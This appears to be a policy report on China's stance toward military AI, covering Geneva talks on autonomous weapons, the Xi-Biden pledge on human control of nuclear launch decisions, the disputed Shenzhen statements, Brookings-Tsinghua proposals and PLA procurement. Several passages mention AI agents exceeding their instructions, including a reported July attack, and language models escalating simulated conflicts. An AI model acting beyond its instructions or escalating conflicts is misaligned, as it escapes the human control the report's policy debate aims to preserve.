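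Under the consensus rule, 98 was not enough. The most detailed account of what followed is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so he was not neutral, but he recorded the successive drafts closely.

| When | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
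| Thursday evening | Rival options in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
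| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text contains neither. Delegates heard that the head of Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States also wanted weaker language. *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a report from the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that Washington suggested spreading any negotiations over five years.

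The change of verb matters because governments that negotiate a protocol have already agreed that they want a treaty and are arguing about its content, while those that elaborate an instrument may spend two years on a text that turns out to be a set of guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. That is true, but Russia or the United States can block it in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026.

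Løvold does not mention China in his account of the final days, and the Associated Press report mainly blames Russia and the United States. These accounts give no evidence that China led the resistance. They also don't show that China wanted a treaty, because once Russia had refused to negotiate, no other government had to reveal how far it would go.

### What would show that China accepts wider limits

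The experts now have two years, and the most useful thing another delegation could do is ask China whether it would ban a munition that nobody can stop after launch because it has no radio link, even if it attacks only radars. China's own definition of acceptable weapons suggests that it should. If China agreed, a weapon would no longer have to meet all five criteria on China's list to be banned, and the ban would start to cover weapons that armies want. If China refused, "always under human control" would mean much less than it seems to.

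China could also agree to turn its requirement for suspension into a binding rule. The rule would have to specify how long a weapon may operate out of contact and what it must do when the link fails, such as return to base or destroy itself. Any army would find this awkward, because it most wants its weapons to keep going when communications are jammed. China could much more easily promise to "enhance" human control, with each country free to decide how, but we would learn very little from that promise.

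Whether China accepts limits on attacking people would be another good test of a change in its position. It has already asked the expert group to treat weapons against personnel separately from weapons against equipment. It has not said that weapons against personnel should face stricter rules, though it is hard to see why else the distinction would matter. China would give up less by agreeing to a ban on developing and producing unacceptable weapons, and not only on using them, since it shows no sign of wanting any, so its agreement would be weaker evidence of a change.

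We may learn as much from the timing of China's support as from its content. China risks little if it backs a binding protocol only after Russia has ruled one out. Its support would be more convincing if it told the expert group early on that conditions were mature, or explained what was still missing.

The hardest test of China's position may come outside Geneva. Løvold argues that governments serious about limits will now have to pursue them elsewhere, presumably in a forum where one country cannot block the rest. China has repeatedly said that the convention is the right place for these talks. If it joined a treaty that the United States and Russia had rejected, it would be accepting limits that its main rival did not share, and few could still call its position empty. Staying out would prove less, because China could cite years of statements in favour of consensus, and some of the other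 countries that stayed out would have no autonomous weapons at all.

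## What China has agreed on AI and nuclear weapons

China has agreed with the United States on one specific limit to military AI: people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and then US president Joe Biden affirmed this in November 2024. Their statement covers the decision itself, but not the software that detects an attack, drafts a response or breaks into the other side's command network. In November 2026 a member of Donald Trump's cabinet claimed that Xi had agreed to something much broader. The two governments have published no joint text of that agreement, and the Chinese account of the meeting differs.

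### The statement in Lima

Xi and Biden met alongside an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, according to Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Saalman, who traces the agreement to official talks on AI that the two governments held in Geneva that May.

Xi and Biden did not sign a joint document, but each government published its own account of the meeting, and both accounts include the agreement. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese foreign ministry text of 17 November as its source for the agreement, so readers can confirm that China agreed without relying on the US account.

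The two governments started from different policies, though. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, so Biden had promised more on his own than he and Xi promised together. China has no published equivalent. Saalman found little official information about its nuclear command, and she writes that its definition of human control remains unclear. The American promise may not last, since the Trump administration had not published its own nuclear review when she wrote.

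In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government went back to more general language, asking for human control of "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change. That may be reading too much into one omission, since nuclear weapons are presumably relevant and the government has not disowned what Xi affirmed in Lima. But the government could explain away a phrase about weapons in general more easily than one about nuclear weapons.

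### What the words cover

Suppose an infrared satellite picks up a flash over the Pacific. Software classifies the flash as a missile launch, and another program drafts three responses and estimates the deaths from each. A leader picks one, a network carries the order, and a crew fires. Only the leader's choice clearly falls within Xi and Biden's wording.

| Stage | What AI might do | Covered by the Lima wording? |
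|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify a flash as a missile launch | No |
| Advice | Rank targets and draft responses | No |
| Decision | Order a launch | Yes |
| Communication | Choose how to route the order through damaged networks | No |
| Execution | Reassign targets after the order to fire | Unclear |
| Attack on the opponent's command network | Break in and disable it | No |

*AI, NC3 and the future of strategic stability*, a paper from the Singapore research institute RSIS, makes the same distinction between the decision to use nuclear weapons and the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Jamestown Foundation adds that there are many ways to bring AI into these systems while keeping people involved, from processing warning data to autonomous targeting.

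The gap over advice is probably the most important, because a leader can only choose among the options he sees. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of responses generated by an algorithm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, describes how overwhelmed officers could approve whatever the machine suggests. He cites a press account in which an operator using Maven, the American targeting software, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. These were conventional targets, but a leader facing incoming missiles would also be short of time.

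Ford does not conclude that governments should keep AI out of nuclear advice. As he understands the American system, a president with only minutes to respond would choose from a fairly limited set of attacks that planners had already prepared. If he wanted to spare a particular city or add a military base, his staff might not be able to work out a new plan in time. Software could perhaps do this and estimate the civilian deaths. On this view, a ban on AI advice might leave the president with less control over what he was ordering. This is a good argument against a blanket ban if the software is reliable and the president can tell when it is wrong.

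Xi and Biden also left open which people must be in control, so a launch decided by one person on bad advice would still comply with the Lima wording. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. In China, nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, whose orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, according to a study that Saalman cites. The purges had reduced the commission to two members by August 2026.

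It is less clear whether a leader could give the order in advance. Ford describes Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system apparently designed to launch Moscow's remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the general staff. Ford believes Russia still has it in service. A leader who switched on such a system could say he controlled the decision, because he had chosen the conditions for launch. A commander could make much the same argument about using a loitering munition.

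### Conventional war with nuclear consequences

Ford worries more about AI in conventional war than about AI in nuclear command. In his view, leaders of two nuclear powers at war have to try to win the conventional fight without frightening the other side into using nuclear weapons. Software could become very good at the conventional fight, because speed and destroyed targets are easy to measure, but Ford doubts that anyone could train it to judge how a frightened government will react. It might therefore recommend a strike on a command post shared with nuclear units, the danger that Yuan described.

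The United States makes this harder by using two standards. According to Saalman, it accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions but asks only for "human judgement" over conventional force. Some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so Washington would have to decide which standard applies to the software that manages them. China would face a similar question if it ever spelled out what human control requires, because its missile force has both conventional and nuclear missions.

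Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks that separating the two kinds of delivery system is often technically infeasible. He would rather both governments got better at judging, in real time, what the other's systems are doing and why. That seems realistic, but they would need more surveillance and data analysis, probably with AI, to compensate for uncertainty that AI helped create.

### How much China gave up

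Ford calls the Lima statement "low-hanging fruit" because the decision to use nuclear weapons is the last power national leaders would want to hand to a computer. He is mostly right. Both governments have a self-interested reason to keep the promise, which matters because neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

But the Soviet Union did build Dead Hand, presumably because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. Chinese specialists fear that China would lose its missiles in a first strike, which could give Beijing a similar reason to automate retaliation. Beijing therefore gave up an option that it might one day want, even if it does not want it now.

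Future promises about AI that advises leaders or warns of attack would be harder to keep than a rule that keeps leaders in charge, which they have little reason to break. They might have a strong reason to cheat on a rule that slowed their warning system by five minutes, for example. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) includes the difficulty of verifying international agreements among its five principles for using AI in the nuclear field.

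### Silence at the nuclear treaty conference

China had an obvious opportunity to restate the principle in April and May 2026, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met for their review conference. Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the conference on 29 April that preventing nuclear war was the top priority, asked for a treaty on no first use and criticised American missile defences, but did not mention AI (Sun, 2026). The *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), which dealt with nuclear disarmament, did not mention it either.

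Sun's department is formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report from September 2026, so the omission was not because AI fell outside its remit. There was also a precedent for raising the subject. Saltini and Pan connect the Lima statement with a paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to the previous NPT review in 2022.

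One possible explanation is that China preferred to talk about no first use, a policy it has held for decades and the United States has refused to adopt. A no-first-use treaty would also forbid a president from ordering a first nuclear strike, which a commitment to human control would not. But talking about AI in nuclear command would invite questions about China's own systems. The delegation said that nuclear powers should decide on transparency voluntarily and without compromising their security. Sun added that China had no interest in an American-style multilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control, which he called an attempt to shift responsibility onto others.

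China has not accepted a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, though United Nations officials sometimes make the international consensus sound wider than it is. Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agreed nuclear command and control should remain "strictly outside the ambit of AI". That goes far beyond what Xi and Biden said. It is also hard to reconcile with the Arms Control Association's account, in which the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to those systems. Geiss may be describing what governments say they want in general terms.

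### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Xi and Trump discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that when Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs. The next day, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including quite ordinary software. The difference in names is probably harmless, but it could confuse readers comparing the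 two governments' statements.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

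| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua | Shenzhen, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | Xi and Biden | Xi, speaking to Trump | Xi and Trump |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in general | "Any military decisions" by AI, and autonomy in "major military actions" |
| What it requires | Human control | Human control | Human involvement |
| Who published it | Both governments | China | One American official, in an interview |

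The public record shows no joint text for the broader agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian summary of the Chinese account, includes Xi's proposal on AI but no answer from Trump. The Chinese account does quote Trump on Taiwan, where his words suited Beijing.

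This is a reason to be careful with Bessent's version. China's defence ministry had spent much of the year criticising American military AI, so China would have had good reason to publicise an American promise to keep people involved. Bessent may have turned a general conversation into an agreement. Or Xi may have agreed without either government wanting to put it in writing. The idea fits what Chinese ministries have said since 2021, and a written limit on military AI would have been awkward for Trump, who said during the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

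Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement he describes would restrict very little. He began with "any" military decision but ended by saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A general who approved an air campaign would meet that condition even if software then picked every target. Armed forces could easily comply while delegating far more than they do today. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

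### Proposals from the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into working safeguards. Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed ways to do this in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which helps inform official discussions. Reuters reported that neither government had publicly endorsed their proposals.

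Members of the dialogue had already discussed how to prioritize dangers. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson distinguished measures that make an AI crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm once one has begun. Governments would normally rank dangers by multiplying likelihood by severity, but she pointed out that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood. Red lines and rules about authority are meant to prevent a crisis, while a hotline is mainly useful once one has begun.

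#### Red lines around nuclear command

Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The rule on nuclear use mostly repeats what Xi and Biden affirmed, but the rule on attacks would be new.

Governments would first have to decide what counts as nuclear command. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many other networks feed into them or could do so. Giving China a list would show Chinese hackers the most valuable targets, but without one, a Chinese program might enter a nuclear command system without anyone in Beijing realising it. The two governments could perhaps define the systems by function,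 such as missile warning, without naming networks, but an AI agent inside an unfamiliar server would still have to recognise the server's function.

Verification would be very hard, for two reasons given by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replied to Sisson in the earlier Brookings publication. Software with military uses is likely to be in civilian networks too, and an outsider can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspectors who learned enough to check compliance would also learn enough to find weaknesses. China's insistence on voluntary transparency makes such inspections even less likely.

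In a crisis that lasts only minutes, a red line can work only through decisions that engineers and commanders made earlier. If both sides had built their cyber programs to avoid nuclear networks, there would be fewer intrusions to misread. A government that still found an intrusion would have no time to determine whether it broke the rule. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection as Kahl, wants the two countries to define their red lines and recognise each other's. That would at least tell each side which actions the other considers most dangerous.

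#### Human authority over cyberattacks

Sisson would let only humans launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered. The Hugging Face attack in July had already shown that AI agents can exceed their instructions.

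Her rule would still let a general order such an attack. Kahl goes further and suggests that the two countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command at all. China has more reason to want Kahl's version, because a deliberate attack on its command network might stop it from retaliating. But China would also have to give up the same option against the United States.

A victim could prove a breach of Kahl's pledge more easily than a breach of Sisson's rule. For Kahl's pledge, investigators would only have to find AI-driven software in a nuclear network and trace it to the other government. For Sisson's rule, they would also have to prove that nobody had approved the attack, and the evidence would be in the attacker's own records. The attacker could produce an approval afterwards, but that would mean admitting to a deliberate attack on nuclear command.

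The rule would be reasonably practical even when events move quickly, since an attacker chooses when to begin and can wait for an officer's approval. Defence is harder, because a program that protects a network may have to respond in seconds. Jiang describes a case in which a defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates. Sisson's rule would help most if it treated any action inside the other country's networks as an attack, even when the program's owner called it self-defence. Defensive software could then block an intruder immediately but would need permission to follow the intruder into the other country's networks.

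#### A shared definition of human control

Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. This would address the biggest weakness in what China has agreed so far. SIPRI found limited clarity among governments about this term and related ones such as "human-in-the-loop".

The dialogue's experience shows how slow this could be. Its members prepared parallel glossaries, one written by American experts and the other by Chinese experts, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The glossaries help each side understand what the other means, but they don't provide a common definition. Jiang wrote in a policy brief in May that defining the phrase in practice would take more research on actual military uses of AI.

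Sun's reply to Sisson shows where the two sides might disagree. For nuclear command, he would require a human either in the loop, approving each action, or on the loop, with a veto. An American who heard "human control over the decision" would probably assume that no weapon is launched until the president approves. A system that launched unless someone vetoed it could meet Sun's requirement as worded. He surely does not want such a system, though, since he says that human control must be demonstrable and complains that in many systems the person's role is only formal or symbolic.

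A useful definition would state what the person must be able to do. For nuclear warning, it might require that he can see the original sensor data, that he has a realistic alternative to launching, and that doing nothing never causes a launch. Governments could test their own officers by feeding false alarms into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject. Governments would be reluctant to share the results, since an opponent could learn which false alarms are likely to fool the officers. Kahl suggests exchanging testing principles and procedures without the computer code. This exchange would reveal less but also prove less.

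A definition takes no time to apply in a crisis if designers have already built the system to meet it. A definition that includes a minimum time for thought is harder to follow. Suppose the two governments agreed that a leader must have at least ten minutes to review a warning. A government that feared losing its missiles within five minutes would either break the rule or count some of the computer's work as part of the review. It could comply more safely if it made its missiles harder to destroy.

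#### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang's last proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's AI did something strange, its government could call the other to explain that it was a mistake, that nobody had approved it, or that officials were still finding out what had happened. The incident channel that Washington announced about two weeks later looks similar, though the timing does not prove that officials took the idea from him.

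A hotline is the easiest of the four proposals to check, because either side can test it by calling when there is no crisis. It is harder to check whether a message is true. A government that had ordered an attack would have every reason to claim it was an accident, so the victim might ignore an honest message. Kahl would have the two countries agree on ways to authenticate text and voice messages and promise not to fake each other's communications with AI. These steps would confirm the caller's identity but not his account of the attack. He would be more convincing if he also shut down the program while the other side watched its activity stop.

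The main problem is how slowly China responds in a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks might be over before officials in Beijing were authorised to reply.

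China could fix part of this without revealing anything about its nuclear forces. Xi could authorise duty officers in advance to send a few standard messages, such as "we did not order this" or "we are stopping it", and to acknowledge any they receive. China and the United States could then rehearse with invented incidents and time the replies. This would let fairly junior officers speak to the Americans before Xi had decided what to say, which the Party has been very reluctant to allow.

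## Whether the stated concerns restrain what China builds

Concern about losing control of AI has led China to regulate its civilian developers, but it is hard to find a weapon that the PLA has given up for that reason. It is equally hard to find proof that a Chinese weapon has attacked anyone without supervision. Most of what outsiders can see, such as contracts and parades, would look much the same whether or not Chinese officials took their own warnings seriously.

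Sincere concern may not restrain what China builds, though people who argue about this often treat sincerity and restraint as the same thing. A general could fear that drone swarms will get out of control and still order them because he expects the Americans to build them first. Another general with no interest in ethics might reject a swarm because it failed its tests.

### The sceptics' case

China's promises have barely restricted what it builds so far. Few armies want the weapons it would ban, and few leaders would let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The PLA can keep both promises without changing its plans for drones or targeting software.

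Stricter rules might constrain the United States more than China. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, an American policy report, argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, cheap enough to lose and able to finish a mission without human control where jamming makes communication impossible. China would presumably do the jamming. Under China's definition of an acceptable weapon, people must be able to suspend it at any time. If that definition became law, the United States would have to give up these weapons or find a radio link that China could not jam. American jamming would cause the PLA the same problem, though probably a smaller one, since the PLA would be fighting close to its own coast.

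Chinese leaders have also told the PLA to move faster on AI. Yuan reports that Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" at the 2022 Party congress. Bresnick quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, who called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", a reference to a driver gaining ground on a bend while others brake.

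Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, most directly accuses China of bad faith. According to The Washington Times (2025), he argued that Chinese military writings contradict Xi's promises to Biden about using military AI responsibly, because the writings reveal plans for extensive, unrestrained robot weapons.

Whether armed robots would break Xi's promise depends on which promise Wortzel means. Xi could keep his word on nuclear decisions and still build any number of them. But Saalman notes that Xi and Biden also affirmed the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way. Neither government has said what "prudent" rules out, though a definition would surely exclude unrestrained robots. Wortzel's evidence is also a selective guide to policy, since other officers want a person to hold a veto.

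The summary line for his own essay in *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024) describes a PLA struggling to balance political control with technological progress. If that is right, the Party's wish to stay in charge could slow the development of autonomous weapons more than anything its diplomats say.

Sheena Greitens, who directs the Asia Policy Program at a Texas research centre, is less certain than Wortzel. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, she asks whether several states' pledges to keep humans in the loop for nuclear decisions are credible or "temporary and tactical". She also raises the difficulty of verifying these pledges, which is a reason to doubt American pledges as well as Chinese ones.

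### The case that the concern is real

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the domestic debate in official, military and academic sources, and shows that Chinese officers and engineers argue among themselves about losing control of AI. They would have little reason to do so if China had invented the concern for foreign negotiators. Some of the debate is in newspapers that foreigners also read. The technical journals are better evidence, because engineers are not trying to impress diplomats when they complain there about problems such as mislabelled sonar data.

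The same study helps explain why a sincere concern might not restrain anyone. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson found that Chinese writers base military ethics on national sovereignty instead of universal rules, and want the Party to lead human control. They also found that China uses ambiguity strategically, to cooperate abroad while protecting its own security. An officer can therefore believe in human control but deny that foreigners have a right to define it.

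Commanders also want weapons that carry out their orders, and in a war this self-interest is probably a more reliable source of caution than a promise. But it restrains the PLA only while AI is unreliable. According to NDU Press (2025), some PLA articles say that current AI cannot completely replace people and should help them draw up and test plans. Other writers expect AI decision-making to develop in phases, starting with a commander asking a language model about similar wars in history. Objections to the limits of current AI weaken with every improvement, while the objection that a machine cannot bear responsibility still applies but leaves more room for argument about how closely a person has to supervise.

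This kind of caution also depends on having commanders who can recognise bad advice. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, or FPRI (2025), argues that China is using AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. Officers who need these tools because they lack that experience may therefore also be less able to tell when the tools are wrong. Lim goes further, arguing that the PLA may no longer be able to keep its promise of final human authority.

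### Where the two readings differ

Chinese officials have never promised to stop building military AI, so more spending on it would not show that their concern about losing control of AI is insincere. The table compares what we should expect to find if the concern restrains what China builds with what we should expect if it does not.

| Evidence | If the concern restrains | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
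| Spending on military AI | Rises, with a growing share for testing | Rises, with little for testing |
| Weapons on display | New drones and robots | New drones and robots |
| Delays and cancellations | Some, because people could not control the system | Only for cost or poor performance |
| Military rules on autonomy | Strict, though perhaps secret | Loose or absent |
| Domestic writing | Doubts that become design requirements | Doubts that end in calls for better technology |
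| Civilian developers | Hold back models that fail safety tests | Do whatever inspectors check |

Cancellations and internal rules would best show whether the stated concerns restrain what China builds, but outsiders know least about these. They know most about spending and displays, which would look the same or nearly the same either way.

### What the PLA requests and buys

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) is the largest public study of PLA purchases. It covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations between January 2023 and December 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The sample includes logistics software, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. It excludes everything classified, so it almost certainly understates what the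 PLA buys.

Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the fairest comparison is between May to December of each year. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, though the study reports 16 percent. Their total value rose 12.5 percent. This growth is consistent with the stated concerns either restraining what China builds or not. A breakdown by purpose would be more useful, because the sample also includes technology for testing and evaluation. If that technology's share were growing, it would suggest that worries about reliability were affecting spending.

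Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published over the same two years. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to spot camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines from sonar data or predict political events abroad. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Such short deadlines leave little time for thorough testing, although the PLA could still test a system before giving it to troops.

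The requests about targeting seem at first to show restraint, because hardly any concerned choosing a weapon or attacking, the steps where human control matters most. American doctrine divides targeting into finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few concerned assessing damage.

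The PLA may want people to keep those steps, but the lack of requests in this sample for software that decides when a drone fires is very weak evidence of that. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA presumably buys through less public channels, and they set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. Drone-firing software would probably be in one of those two groups.

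The PLA also asked for tools to find hidden backdoors in its networks, and for a deepfake detector that combined four models. It evidently takes deception seriously enough to pay for defences, but this spending doesn't show that its concern will keep people in charge. The tools could lead to more autonomy, because an army that trusts its data has less reason to keep a person checking it.

The requests do not show whether they led to working systems. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual ones because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check the examples.

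### Prototypes, parades and deployed weapons

Even seeing a finished weapon may not reveal how independently it operates. Suppose a brigade receives 50 drones that can attack with or without an operator's approval. In peacetime, its commander requires approval for every strike because he doesn't trust the software. In a war, jamming cuts the radio links, so he switches the requirement off. Satellite photos of the drones would look the same in both cases.

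As far as public reports show, several of the better-known Chinese systems are still prototypes. Defense One (2025) describes Aiwu LLM+, from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, which uses language models and a virtual assistant to help plan tasks within command systems. It also describes a Chinese program that adapts its strategy to different opponents, but doubts that the program would work in real combat, where it might behave unpredictably. The PLA would have good reason to keep such a program out of service for now, whatever its views on human control.

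At the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade proves that the hardware exists and that the government wants people to see it, but not that the aircraft can fight on their own or that fighting units have them.

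Daily Excelsior's *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* (2025) reports that a drone maker in Chengdu sold the PLA a full combat system, and that a leading Beijing university received a commission to improve how groups of drones coordinate and find targets. The sale is stronger evidence of what China builds, because the PLA acquired a weapon, whereas the research it paid for may never be used in one. Neither case shows whether a person approves the strikes.

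China has also displayed robot dogs armed with machine guns, and Yuan lists robot dogs that run on DeepSeek's AI among the systems the PLA is pursuing. An armed robot is not necessarily autonomous, because a soldier may decide by remote control when it fires. Kania wrote in a 2020 Brookings paper that weapons described or advertised as "autonomous" had built on China's existing drones and missiles, and that it was difficult to judge how sophisticated they were. The hardware has improved a great deal since then, but its autonomy is still difficult to judge from outside because it depends mostly on software.

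The televised tests of January 2026, in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, are probably the best public sign that close supervision is becoming impractical, though they were still tests. China has not fought a major war since it began building these systems, so the lack of known unsupervised killings is poor evidence of restraint.

### AI in nuclear-related systems

Saalman's SIPRI survey of nuclear-related systems is more cautious in the body than in the summary, so someone who quoted only the summary could easily present likely uses of AI as confirmed ones. In the summary, she writes that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles, which steer at great speed towards a target. In the body, she writes that AI "would" improve the DF-26's accuracy against moving ships, that two types of bomber "may" include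 some AI, and that one cruise missile "potentially" does. She found no discussion of AI for the missiles on China's submarines.

The evidence on satellites is firmer. Saalman reports that in April 2022 China equipped Jilin-1, a commercial satellite, with AI that identified small objects with 95 percent precision. The next month, another satellite with AI tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. China's nuclear specialists worry that American AI will track their missile launchers in much the same way. This worry has evidently not stopped China from developing AI that tracks American forces, though a carrier at sea is far easier to find than a truck-mounted launcher in the mountains.

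None of this breaks the agreement in Lima, because satellites and missile guidance systems do not decide to use nuclear weapons.

Chinese military researchers have also connected an experimental AI to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. Saalman cites research outside China in which language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, partly because their training texts contain more about how wars escalate than about how they calm down. She also reports that the PLA uses DeepSeek's AI for non-combat support. Keeping language models out of combat could be a deliberate safety limit, or the PLA may not have got that far yet. Observers could tell which only once the models worked well enough for the PLA to want to use them in combat.

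### Rules on autonomy

The United States has a public rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. American AI policy can also change quickly. In January 2025, for example, Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI.

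Saalman covers China's official papers on military AI in some detail and mentions no equivalent rule for the PLA. The PLA may still have one, since it does not publish most of its weapons regulations. A strict rule would help China's diplomats if they could show it to other governments, so the lack of any mention slightly supports the sceptics, though the PLA might prefer secrecy even when openness would help.

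One report describes an internal limit. Chen writes in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and that scientists at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College therefore confine their "virtual commander" to a laboratory. There it leads simulated wars and imitates human commanders, including their personalities. Any army would keep an experimental AI commander in a laboratory, so the ban may not be the reason for the confinement. If it is, this is the clearest case of a Chinese rule restraining military AI. A ban on leading the armed forces would still leave open whether a drone may choose its own target, or how far a general may rely on software that only advises him.

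The government has announced another restriction that probably costs Chinese companies money. According to Saalman, it said in a May 2025 white paper on national security that it had banned the export of all civilian uncrewed vehicles for military purposes. The ban limits what foreign armies can buy from China but does not limit the PLA.

### Civilian developers

The case that these concerns restrain what China builds is stronger for civilian AI. In December 2024, Paul Triolo wrote in the same issue of *Defense Dossier* as Wortzel that China was arguably ahead of the United States in thinking through how to regulate AI. He also described several Chinese institutes developing new ways to test models for safety. Triolo advises companies on China and has close ties to its AI sector, so he is well informed but not detached.

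Regulators have since made more specific demands in the May 2026 policy on agents. A developer who takes them seriously has to build permissions, records and a way to stop the agent into the product. This is a modest restraint, since it changes how companies build agents but doesn't tell them to build fewer or weaker ones.

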